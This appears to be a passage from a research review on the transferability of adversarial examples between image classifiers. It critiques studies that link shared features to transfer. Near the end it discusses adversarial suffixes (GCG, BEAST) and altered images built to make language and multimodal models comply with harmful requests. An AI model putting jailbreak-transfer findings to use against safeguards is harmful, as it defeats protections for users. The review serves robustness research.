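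$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert}$$

The same perturbation changes the target's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_t \approx g_t \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g_t \rVert \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

An attacker with full access to the target could raise its loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of that maximum that the transferred attack achieves. If the limit applies to each pixel value rather than to total length, the best attack is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, and the target's loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of $g_t$'s entries, each multiplied by the sign of the matching entry in $g_s$.

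An attack can transfer even when the cosine between two networks' gradients is small. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, positive or negative. If the gradients have a cosine of 0.2, a transferred attack raises the target's loss a fifth as much as a direct attack, but about 11 times as much as random noise typically changes it. An attacker can also compensate for poor alignment with a larger perturbation, which may be why Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer rise so steeply when they used larger perturbations.

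The factor $\lVert g_t \rVert$ does not depend on the source. If the target's loss is nearly flat around the image, the target resists attacks from every source, including sources that share all its features. A low transfer rate can therefore result from a robust target as well as from a lack of similarity between the models.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each source on a separate 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included linear classifiers, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each with strong and weak regularization, a training penalty that keeps the learned function simple. When the gradients of two models were better aligned, the perturbations made on them were more similar, and the target's error rate under the transferred attack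 was closer to its error rate under a direct one. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings also held for software that detects malicious Android apps. These are good tests of the formula, but the neural networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons for the digits.

Attacks made on strongly regularized source models transferred better on average. Demontis and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a landscape. A complex model's landscape is bumpy, so an attack can end at a nearby peak that exists only in that model. A simpler model has broad slopes that other models are more likely to share. The model-specific peaks resemble the sharp dips in the loss where Crawford and colleagues later found adversarial bugs.

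Attacks can also transfer to random forests, where the formula does not apply. A forest's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful input gradient, but attacks made on most of the other models fooled the forests with small perturbations. A rule in one tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust in the malware test, where an attack could change only a few of the 5,000 input values.

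The formula also becomes less accurate as perturbations grow. If the target's gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the error is at most $K\varepsilon^2/2$, so doubling the perturbation can quadruple it. Attacks with many steps also recompute the source's gradient at each new point, and the alignment there may differ. Alignment therefore explains much of the effect of a small step but does not determine how well a whole attack transfers. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which develops an attack on radar systems, gives an example. With ResNet18 as the source and three other networks as targets, an existing attack, VMI-FGSM, had the best gradient alignment during its steps, but the paper's own attack transferred better. The paper suggests that VMI-FGSM ended in narrow regions where the source and target losses happened to coincide.

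### What a Jaccard score leaves out

The gradient formula makes it possible to say exactly which part of transfer a count of shared units could capture. Take a layer that all information from the input must pass through, and let $a_u$ be the activation of unit $u$. By the chain rule,

$$g = \nabla_x L = \sum_u \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_u}\, \nabla_x a_u$$

The first factor is how strongly the loss depends on the unit. The second is the change to the image that activates the unit fastest. Activation times gradient, the attribution used to choose units for the Jaccard score, includes a close variant of the first factor, with the class score in place of the loss, but omits the second.

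For a source with activations $a_u$ and a target with activations $b_v$, the alignment of the two gradients depends on

$$g_s \cdot g_t = \sum_u \sum_v \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial a_u}\, \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial b_v}\, \left(\nabla_x a_u \cdot \nabla_x b_v\right)$$

A matched pair of important units adds to this sum only if the same small changes to the image affect both units. Unmatched pairs also contribute, so a rotated copy can have a gradient cosine of 1 even if its units have no counterparts.

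Two networks can have a Jaccard similarity of 1 even when their input gradients are orthogonal. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every natural image. One network outputs the activation of a unit that copies the first pixel, and the other outputs the activation of a unit that copies the second. On natural images the two units have a correlation of 1 and equal attributions, so the Jaccard similarity is 1. But each network responds only to the pixel it copies, so an attack that changes only the first pixel does not change the second network's output. Better unit matching would miss this difference if it also relied on natural images. A researcher would have to compare how the units respond to small perturbations.

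Multiplying by the activation causes a further mismatch. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.1, and another has an activation of 0.01 and a derivative of 5. The first has an attribution of 1 and the second 0.05, so the second may be left off the list. But if an attack raises both activations by the same amount, the second changes the output 50 times as much. Attributions computed on clean truck photographs rank units by how much they contribute to the output for those photographs, and the units that an attack exploits may be nearly inactive on them.

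### Theorems on shared adversarial directions

Two papers from 2018 proved that accurate classifiers must have some weaknesses in common, without referring to anything inside them. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, define an adversarial direction as one in which a large enough step changes a correct answer. Their simplest theorem concerns two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Among all the linear classifiers that do so, let $w^*$ be the weights of the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A standard result expresses these weights through the training examples:

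$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

Now take any other linear classifier, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, that gets every training example right by a margin of at least γ. Then

$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0$$

The offset drops out because the $\alpha_i y_i$ add up to zero. Since the dot product is positive, moving an example of class $y$ along $-y\,w^*$ lowers the classifier's score for the true class until the predicted class changes. The direction $w^*$ is therefore adversarial for every linear classifier that fits the data.

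Charles and colleagues extended this to linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source. They assumed that the data and weights are bounded and that each classifier is confidently right on most of its training set. With high probability, moving inputs in a single direction then fools both classifiers on a large part of both training sets. They also proved a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs) whose output weights are all nonnegative. In these networks, one class occupies a convex region, so the direction from any training example of that class to any example of the other class eventually leads out of the region.

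None of these theorems limits the size of the step, and a large enough step towards the other class could change the input's true class. They also prove only that a shared direction exists, while a transfer attack uses the direction of the source classifier's gradient. For example, suppose that in two dimensions $w^*$ points along the horizontal axis, one classifier's weight vector is 50° above it, and another's is 50° below. Both vectors have a positive dot product with $w^*$, but their cosine with each other is −0.17, so an attack that follows the first classifier's gradient makes the second more confident in the right answer.

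In their experiments, transfer depended heavily on the type of model used to make the attack. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Attacks made on the neural networks transferred to other neural networks and, to a lesser degree, to the linear classifiers. Attacks made on the linear classifiers fooled the neural networks only slightly more often than random noise did. This fits poorly with the early proposal by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data.

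*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) limits the size of the perturbation and proves a theorem that covers classifiers of any kind, but the theorem relies on strong assumptions about the data.

1. A generator turns $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers into an image.
2. The generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving a distance $r$ in those numbers changes the image by at most $Cr$, for some constant $C$.
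3. The two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction κ of the generated images.
4. Neither classifier assigns more than $\tfrac12 - \kappa$ of the images to any one class.

Then the share of images for which a single perturbation of length at most η changes both classifiers' answers is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2 / 2C^2} - 2\kappa$$

For $\eta = 2C$ and classifiers that disagree on 1% of images, this is about 81%. If images are scaled so that their typical length is about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, a perturbation of size $2C$ is small relative to that length only when $d$ is large compared with $C^2$. The result holds because, in a high-dimensional normal distribution, most points in any region that contains at most half of the probability lie close to the region's edge.

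Because the theorem makes no assumption about how a classifier works, it would apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small perturbations, then smooth, high-dimensional generators of this kind can't describe natural images. Like the linear theorems, this one proves only that a shared perturbation exists, not that an attack on one model would find it or that both models would give the same wrong answer.

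### Agreement on the data is not enough

Gupta and colleagues assume that two networks agree on every possible input. Training encourages agreement only on inputs like the training data, and adversarial examples differ slightly from those inputs. High accuracy constrains a network's outputs on natural images, but it constrains much less how those outputs change in the thousands of directions that lead away from the images.

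Several results suggest that this gap is wide. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were sensitive to different input regions from one another. The mismatch was just as large between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, and transfer was weak in both cases. Adversarially trained classifiers had similar sensitive regions, and between them plain PGD transferred about as well as the more elaborate OPS attack. All these models behaved alike on the clean images, so transfer varied with how they behaved near those images. Ordinary pairs do share some weaknesses, since OPS often fools targets that plain gradient steps rarely fool. As in the existence theorems, shared directions existed, but the source's plain gradient did not lead to them.

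*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies the models that perform almost as well as the best one. It proves that how well an attack transfers between two linear models depends directly on how similar the models are. In an experiment with simple neural networks, the researchers attacked the best model and then looked for the near-optimal model that performed best on the altered data. The stronger the attack, the less the chosen model agreed with the best model's predictions on the original data. Models that perform about equally well can therefore differ enough to change whether an attack transfers.

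Models that combine images with text are a harder case for the view. Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why two earlier teams had failed to find altered images that would make several such models obey harmful requests. These attacks change the input, so they should transfer if the models compute similar functions. Gupta and colleagues argue that each model uses its own projector to convert the image into vectors for its language model, so an image attack acts like an attack on the activations. But every image classifier also processes the pixels through its own first layers, and attacks often transfer between classifiers. The projectors therefore explain the difference only if they make the models' overall responses to small image changes less similar than those of two classifiers. Even then, the view does not explain why classifiers respond so similarly.

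Shared features are one possible explanation for transfer. If two networks rely on the same fragile texture, their input gradients have a component in common. *Defense That Attacks* found that attacks usually transferred poorly between ordinarily trained networks but strongly between some pairs with closely related architectures, an exception it attributes to highly similar feature extractors. The paper based this explanation on maps of which image regions mattered to each network and did not test whether the networks' internal features corresponded.

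Similar behaviour and shared features are therefore not always competing explanations. Aligned gradients may be the immediate cause of transfer, and shared features may be why the gradients align. The view does imply that once two networks' responses to perturbed inputs are fixed, nothing else about their internals can affect whether an attack on the input transfers.

### Where behaviour and arrangement coincide

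In the linear toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, whose transfer rates rose with geometric similarity, a network's behaviour and its arrangement of features turn out to be the same thing. With encoder directions $v_i$ and decoder directions $w_k$, the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \sum_i (w_k \cdot v_i)\, x_i$$

The table of dot products $w_k \cdot v_i$ fully determines the function. The input gradient of the margin between classes $k$ and $j$ is the difference between rows $k$ and $j$ of this table. Because the trained decoders matched their encoders, the table contains the dot products between the features. Elhage and colleagues had already used such a table in 2022 to calculate the best attack on each feature in their toy networks.

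In the four-class networks A and B from the earlier illustration, the margin's input gradient for an attack from class 1 to class 2 is (−1, 1, 1, −1) in A and (−1, 1, −1, 1) in B. The cosine between them is zero, and the attack from A had no effect on B. For an attack from class 1 to class 3, the gradients are (−2, 0, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. B's gradient is also shorter by a factor of 0.71, so the attack has half the effect in B that it has in A. Yet both networks classify every input correctly when only one class is active at a time. They respond differently to inputs just outside that data because they arrange the same four features differently.

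The two accounts differ once the decoder no longer has to match the encoder. Gupta and colleagues' construction then allows more than rotations, since any invertible $Q$ leaves the best attack unchanged if the decoder compensates. For example, the feature directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but stretching the first dimension threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the decoder divides that dimension by three, every output and every attack stays the same. Angles between features in one layer can therefore change greatly without affecting transfer. A better measure would compare the directions in which a network writes its features with the directions in which later layers read them.

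In the image classifiers with a narrow last layer, the angles between classes determine only the first factor in the expansion of the gradient, which is how strongly the margin depends on each unit of that layer. The second factor is how each unit responds to the pixels, which depends on all the earlier layers and varies from image to image.

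## Does measured overlap predict transfer?

If shared features cause transfer, pairs of networks with more overlap should have higher transfer rates. Researchers can test this by measuring how overlap and transfer correlate across many pairs. If a good measure of overlap showed no correlation with transfer, that would count against the explanation. There is little evidence so far, and the best-known correlation is negative, with lower transfer rates between pairs that overlap more.

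### Similarity of activations

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks, from the small AlexNet to the large RegNet_X_32GF. They tested all 380 ordered pairs of source and target with 14 attack settings. Their first overlap score was the average CKA between the layers of one network and those of the other. Because that average includes comparisons of early layers with late ones, they added a second, Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages CKA only over layers at similar relative depths.

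Neither score predicted transfer consistently. For each source network and attack, Klause and Bunzel correlated the other networks' similarity to the source with the attack's success rate on them. They found signs of a relation when the source was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, and none when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. No attack showed a consistent relation across all sources. With only 19 targets per source, about one in 20 ordinary correlations would be beyond 0.46 in either direction by chance alone. They also used absolute values, so in some of the apparent relations, more similar networks may share fewer adversarial examples.

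Any relation would have been hard to detect in these data. Average CKA varied only from 0.32 to 0.57, and in ten of the 14 attack settings the average success rate was between 89% and 94%. Success varied widely only for untargeted PGD and the untargeted one-step attack. Those two attacks produced some of the highest correlations when AlexNet was the source, but the success rates used to calculate those correlations differed by just seven percentage points.

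The reported transfer success rates are puzzling. Untargeted PGD averaged 46% and targeted PGD 75%, although forcing one particular wrong class is normally much harder than causing any error. Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the source transferred more than 90% of the time, while attacks fooled their own source networks only 87% of the time on average. Both results would make sense if the transfer figures were the share of images that the target still classified correctly, but the paper presents them as success rates. That error would not change the absolute correlations.

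Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict success from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For the black-box attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attacks, its squared error was 94% to 99% lower than the error from always guessing the average. But its error was 25% higher than guessing the average for all untargeted attacks together, and 2% higher for all targeted attacks.

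The good results may have little to do with similarity. The researchers split the pairs at random, so the same networks appeared in both the training and the test data. The number of layers largely identifies a network, so the tree could have learned each target's usual success rate from that number, without using the similarity scores. Testing the tree on networks absent from the training data would have ruled this out. The researchers also found no visible pattern behind the tree's predictions. For example, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, but that pair had one of the lowest success rates.

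An earlier study, *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (Dale, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), found a correlation of 0.56 between shared features and transfer. It used five convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and three sets of images: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), aerial scenes (RESISC45), and objects pasted onto varied backgrounds (SI-Score).

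1. Record the last-layer activations of the source network for every image, and use an algorithm called UMAP to arrange the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
2. Place the target network's activations for the same images on the source's map.
3. Measure the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of points, which is the farthest that any point in one set lies from the nearest point in the other. The researchers scaled it so that 1 means the least overlap.
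4. Attack the source in one step with a limit of 8/255, and record the target's accuracy on the altered images.

Five networks and three image sets give 60 combinations, and the paper lists distances for 53 of them.

The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.56. According to the paper's methods section, low accuracy means a successful attack, so attacks succeeded more where the activations overlapped less. This is the opposite of the abstract's conclusion. The caption of the main plot describes high accuracy as success, which seems to explain the mistake.

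Even the reversed correlation comes mostly from differences between the three sets of images. The paper's data give the following averages and correlations.

| Image set | Combinations | Average distance | Average accuracy after attack | Correlation of distance with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 0.69 | 37% | −0.14 |
| RESISC45 | 16 | 0.46 | 72% | 0.04 |
| SI-Score | 17 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.39 |

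The clothing images had the largest distances and the lowest accuracies, while SI-Score had the smallest distances and the highest accuracies. These differences between sets produce a strong overall correlation, even though distance hardly predicts accuracy within the first two sets. SI-Score is the only set where the relation runs in the direction expected if shared features explain transfer, but accuracy there never fell below 79%, so few attacks succeeded.

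The distance is also a doubtful measure of overlap. To place one network's activations on another's map, Dale and colleagues matched units by number and filled any missing positions with zeros. A copy of the source network with its units shuffled would probably land in a different part of the map, even though every adversarial example would transfer to it.

### Shared designs and shared training data

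In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated several reasons why two networks might share features, but they did not measure internal overlap. A deepfake detector is a classifier that decides whether an image of a face is real or manipulated. They trained 60 of them, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. They then attacked 2,000 manipulated images so that a source detector would accept them as real, and tested the attacked images on every other detector, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each attack. They counted only images that the target detector had correctly flagged before the attack.

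The researchers measured the effect of each shared characteristic by comparing pairs that were similar in other ways. For a shared design, for example, they held fixed the pretraining and training images of both source and target, and compared pairs with matching designs to pairs without. A comparison of all pairs would have been misleading, because those that share a design could also differ from the rest in other ways. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT looks for perturbations that keep working when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or blurred by noise.

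| Characteristic shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer), different designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects were statistically significant and large compared with the average success rates of 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The order of the effects changes with the attack, but an overlap score computed on clean images depends only on the two networks. It therefore ranks the pairs in the same order for every attack and cannot fit both columns equally well. Choosing the important units separately for each attack might help.

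Detectors that start from the same weights may keep many of the same units, but this can explain at most part of why pretraining raises transfer for CW-EOT. Of the 870 matched comparisons behind the pretraining figure, 750 are between different designs, which cannot start from the same weights. Even if shared pretraining had added 100 points in each of the other 120 comparisons, it would still have to add more than eight points on average between different designs. Pretraining on the same task and data therefore makes networks vulnerable to the same attacks even when they have no weights in common.

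This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same data. It also shows that a correlation between overlap and transfer could easily mislead. Shared pretraining increases transfer and may well increase the number of matching units, but attacks need not exploit those units. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors inherit sensitivities from pretraining, but they did not examine gradients or activations to check. They also trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between training runs.

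### Measuring similarity by transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, presented in 2024, reversed the usual question and used transfer to measure how similar two networks are. Write $T_{A \to B}$ for the share of images that fool $B$ after an attack on $A$, counting only images that both networks first classify correctly. Apart from a small floor that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, their score is

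$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left(100 \times \frac{T_{A \to B} + T_{B \to A}}{2}\right)$$

The researchers computed the score with 50-step PGD at 8/255 for 69 ImageNet classifiers, which form 2,346 pairs. The average was 2.73, equivalent to a success rate of about 15%. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights averaged 4.23, or about 69%. When they also varied the training method, for example by changing the data augmentation or using self-supervised learning, the ResNet-50 average fell to 3.27, or about 26%.

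This score measures transfer, so using it to explain transfer is circular. Its rank correlation with average transfer would be perfect for any collection of networks, even networks with no matching units.

We can still test whether an independent measure predicts transfer. Hwang and colleagues did this with 13 aspects of network design across 69 networks. The broad type of network (convolutional, transformer or a third type built from simpler layers) mattered most, followed by the design of the first layers, which turn pixels into activations. This agrees with the finding for deepfake detectors that design affects transfer, although the networks also differed in how their developers had trained them.

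### Similar predictions, different weak directions

Networks can perform equally well on natural images and still be vulnerable to perturbations in different directions. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) showed this with models of human vision. Each model linearly combines the activations of an image network to predict how strongly parts of a person's brain respond to a picture. Models built on 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 predicted responses with similar accuracy in three brain areas, which specialise in faces, bodies and places.

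They then moved each image a single step, too small for people to notice, along one model's input gradient and gave the result to the other models. Among the ordinary models, a perturbation that greatly changed the source model's prediction had little effect on the other models' predictions.

A single direction might miss weaknesses that the models share in other directions. For each model, the researchers therefore computed the set of pixel directions to which its predictions for 50 small brain regions were most sensitive. These sets also overlapped little between ordinary models, and the cosine between two models' most sensitive directions was close to zero. The adversarially trained models shared more directions, and perturbations made on them transferred better.

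The result resembles the earlier example of two units that copy neighbouring pixels. The models all predict the same brain responses, so their outputs correspond without any matching, but they respond to different small changes in the input.

However, these models are only loosely comparable to classifiers. They predict a number rather than a class, so no perturbation pushes an image across a class boundary. Models with equal accuracy may also capture different parts of the brain's response and disagree more than their accuracy suggests. A cosine near zero can still be well above chance, which is only about 0.002 for 224×224-pixel colour images.

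### Jaccard scores for adversarial text

The most relevant Jaccard result comes from language models. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied adversarial text, which is added to a harmful request to make a model comply. They listed the dictionary elements that each text activated most strongly and compared the lists. Texts made on different source models had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36 with one another, but only 0.09 with random text. The researchers concluded that attacks transfer between models because they converge on a shared set of features.

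Each of these scores uses a dictionary from one model. The researchers gave that model two texts from different source models and compared the dictionary elements that each text activated. A high score therefore shows that two attacks activate similar elements in one model, but not that two models have the same features. Other researchers have measured similarity between models directly, in a comparison of 20 language models.

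The baseline also makes the result look stronger than it is. The amount of overlap between random texts is in the paper's appendix.

| Attack | Model whose dictionary is used | Two adversarial texts | Two random texts | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GCG | LLaMA 8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GCG | Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BEAST | Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
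| BEAST | LLaMA 8B | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| BEAST | Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| All | – | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Random texts overlap with each other almost as much as adversarial texts do, and with the Gemma and Mistral dictionaries they overlap as much or more. Only the LLaMA dictionary gives some sign that adversarial texts are unusually alike. The low score of 0.09 shows that adversarial text activates different features from random text, but this would be true of almost any two kinds of writing. Recipes probably share features that legal contracts don't activate, but that wouldn't be evidence that recipes transfer between models.

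There was also little transfer to explain. The median success rate on a model other than the source was 8.75% for GCG and 15.25% for BEAST. Without any adversarial text, the same six models complied with 30.9% of the harmful requests on average, and the median model complied with 25.6%. So in a typical pair, adding adversarial text made on one model lowered the other model's compliance.

Saiyed and colleagues did not report separate overlap scores for attacks that transferred and attacks that failed. If shared features explain transfer, the successful texts should resemble the target's own adversarial texts more than the failed ones do when compared in the target's dictionary. Most texts failed on most other models, so the average overlap of 0.36 probably describes mainly failures. That suggests failed attacks overlap about as much as successful ones, but only a direct comparison could confirm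 it.

### What can distort the correlation

Better overlap measures alone would not settle the matter, because transfer rates depend on several things besides what two networks share.

Measured overlap can't be expected to predict transfer well when nearly every attack succeeds, as Klause and Bunzel reported for most of their settings, or when nearly every attack fails. In both cases, the remaining differences between model pairs are mostly noise. A low average success rate can also hide weaknesses. In Mamede and colleagues' deepfake study, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average from a single source, but the figure rose to 91.9% when an image counted as vulnerable if an attack from any of the other 59 detectors worked. The second figure is an upper limit because it relies on choosing the best source after seeing the results, but it shows that low transfer from one source is little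 evidence that a target is robust.

Some target networks fail regardless of which network the attack comes from. On the clothing images in the study by Dale and colleagues, Inception-v3 had an accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing, under attacks from all four other networks, although the measured distances ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, a large input gradient in the target has this effect. A fairer test compares different sources on the same target, or divides the damage from a transferred attack by the damage from a direct attack of the same size.

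Architecture can create a correlation between overlap and transfer even when overlap has no effect. Suppose that every pair of classifiers within an architecture family has an overlap of about 0.4 and a transfer rate of about 60%, while pairs from different families have about 0.1 and 10%. The correlation across all pairs will be close to 1, even if overlap predicts nothing within either group. The three image sets in the study by Dale and colleagues produced a spurious pattern in the same way. Comparing pairs that match in architecture, pretraining and training data avoids this problem but also narrows the range of transfer rates. Results from Hwang and colleagues suggest varying the training method within one architecture as a compromise. Transfer rates still varied when they did this with ResNet-50, falling from about 69% to about 26%.

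Pairs that share a network are not independent. With 20 networks there are 380 ordered pairs, but each network appears in 38 of them, so one unusually fragile network can shift the results for all 38. Treating the pairs as 380 separate observations makes a chance result look far more certain than it is. Mamede and colleagues dealt with this by removing one detector at a time, together with all its pairs, and measuring how much the estimates changed. Another method is to shuffle the network names in the table of overlap scores many times, leaving the transfer rates unchanged, and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation as strong as the real one.

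Finally, the Jaccard similarity between two models is the same in both directions, but transfer can differ. On the clothing images, ResNet's attack left MobileNet with 79% accuracy, but MobileNet's attack left ResNet with 25%. If the true transfer rates are 60% in one direction and 10% in the other, the best single prediction for both is 35%, which is wrong by 25 points each time. McNeal and Ratan Murty found a consistent imbalance of this kind, with perturbations from adversarially trained models affecting other models more than perturbations from ordinary models did.

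A measure of overlap that depends on which network is the source can help predict transfer only if it captures what the attack uses. Dale and colleagues' distance is such a measure, but it ranked the two directions between ResNet and MobileNet incorrectly. The distance was 0.12 with ResNet as the source and 0.91 with MobileNet as the source, yet the attack did more damage from MobileNet, where the measured overlap was smaller. The one-sided overlap score described earlier is the natural alternative to the Jaccard similarity, but it would have to be higher in the direction where the attack does more damage.

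Adversarial examples do not seem to transfer consistently better in one direction between broad categories of network. Mamede and colleagues compared transfer from transformers to convolutional networks with transfer the other way, and made similar comparisons for pretraining and training data. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Transfer between individual pairs of networks could still be much stronger in one direction, because opposite differences cancel in the averages.

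### The missing direct test

A limited literature search found no study that correlates the Jaccard similarity of matched, highly attributed units with transfer between separately trained classifiers. The closest work on image classifiers, *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019), used a Jaccard index to compare the neurons that attacks disturb most. It compared attacks aimed at ten different classes within a network, but did not compare networks. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the sets of sensitive neurons were similar in the early layers but varied a lot in those near the output.

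A test of whether overlap predicts transfer between two networks should compare them layer by layer and, for targeted attacks, use the same wrong class in both. Early layers could show high overlap whichever class the attack targets, so a single score for the whole network would mix general-purpose units with those that matter for a particular error.

A researcher could train 20 networks of a single architecture from different random weights, using varied training methods. The researcher would select the important units in each network, match them using one set of images, and measure overlap and transfer on another. Attributions on clean images may miss units that become active only under attack, so it would be worth selecting the units again using the source's adversarial examples. The researcher would then test whether, for a given target and attack, adversarial examples from sources that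 overlap more with the target transfer better.

The researcher should also record how closely the networks' input gradients align, and compare the results with and without controlling for that alignment. This would show whether overlap predicts transfer at all, and whether it adds anything to what gradient alignment already predicts. The controlled result needs careful interpretation because, if shared features cause transfer by aligning the gradients, holding alignment fixed would remove the effect under study. The Jaccard similarity might then appear not to predict transfer even though overlap was the underlying cause.

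## Does changing what networks share change transfer?

A correlation between feature overlap and transfer may come from something else that two networks share, such as their pretraining. An experiment that directly changes the overlap rules out such explanations if it changes nothing else that affects transfer.

That condition is hard to meet. Training two networks to be less alike may change their accuracy or shrink their input gradients, and both affect the transfer rate regardless of what the networks share. It may also make the source's perturbations smoother, and smoother perturbations may disturb other networks whether or not they share features with the source. Stevinson and colleagues' toy experiment has a similar weakness, because changing the correlations in the data also changed the task.

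Changing a network's internals can affect transfer only by changing how some network responds to altered images, so this side effect is unavoidable. An experiment can still separate shared features from agreement on natural images, but it has to change the features, keep predictions on unaltered images nearly the same, and show that the transfer rate changes.

### Training two networks to be different

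Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, came close to such an experiment. They first trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST digits with an extra loss term that pushed the two sets of weights a chosen distance apart. The distance had no effect on transfer. Even when the weights were far apart, a linear map could predict one network's late-layer activations from the other's very accurately, on both natural and adversarial images.

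They then penalised that predictability. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two networks' activations in a late layer, with one row for each image in a batch. The best linear prediction of $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ leaves a squared error $SS_{\text{res}}$, while $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the total variation in $Z_2$. The share of the variation that the prediction captures is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

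Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the penalty is

$$\log SS_{\text{total}} - \log SS_{\text{res}} = -\log(1 - R^2)$$

The penalty is about 4.6 when $R^2$ is 0.99 and 0.9 when $R^2$ is 0.6. Both networks also had to classify the digits correctly. The penalty used only natural images, so the training included no adversarial examples.

In the pairs that Wiedeman and Wang plotted, $R^2$ between the networks' strongest directions of variation was 0.991 after ordinary training and 0.605 with the penalty. The penalty reduced transfer considerably for both convolutional and fully connected networks, under both one-step attacks and PGD. This reduction shrank as the perturbation limit rose from 0.05 to 0.2 of the pixel range. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that the largest perturbations produce images unlike anything in the training data, which could fool both networks for unrelated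 reasons.

Accuracy does not explain the fall in transfer. It rose from 94.5% to 95.4% in the convolutional networks and dropped from 98.2% to 96.2% in the fully connected ones. A less accurate target would normally misclassify more adversarial examples. A trivial change in the activations probably didn't cause the fall either. A network could lower $R^2$ by adding large activations that its output layer ignores, but this would not change its outputs or transfer.

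Smaller gradients could also explain the drop in transfer. If the penalty happened to flatten both networks' losses, attacks from any source would transfer less. Wiedeman and Wang measured transfer only within pairs, so attacks from an unrelated third network would be a useful check. If those attacks fooled the decorrelated networks as often as they fooled ordinary networks, the drop would be specific to the pair. Even without this check, the experiment is good evidence that networks can agree on natural digits, differ in their features and share fewer adversarial examples. It doesn't separate the effect of shared features from that of aligned gradients, because decorrelation probably changes both.

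Wiedeman and Wang also combined decorrelation with DVERGE, a method that takes more computation. It searches for each network's non-robust features and trains the other networks to rely on different ones. Attacks transferred less between pairs that started with decorrelation than between pairs that started with ordinary training. The researchers suspect that decorrelation also reduces transfer by making the networks learn different non-robust features, but they did not test this directly.

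Another experiment varied how many layers two networks shared. It used an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) with two paths of six layers each. In the basic version, the paths shared all but the middle two layers. A classifier then labelled both rebuilt images, and the attack tried to make both labels wrong. At least one label stayed correct more often when four layers were separate, and more often still when all six were. A perturbation that takes effect in a shared layer damages both paths, which is a clear case of a shared mechanism. However, separate layers also gave the system more weights, which may explain some of the improvement.

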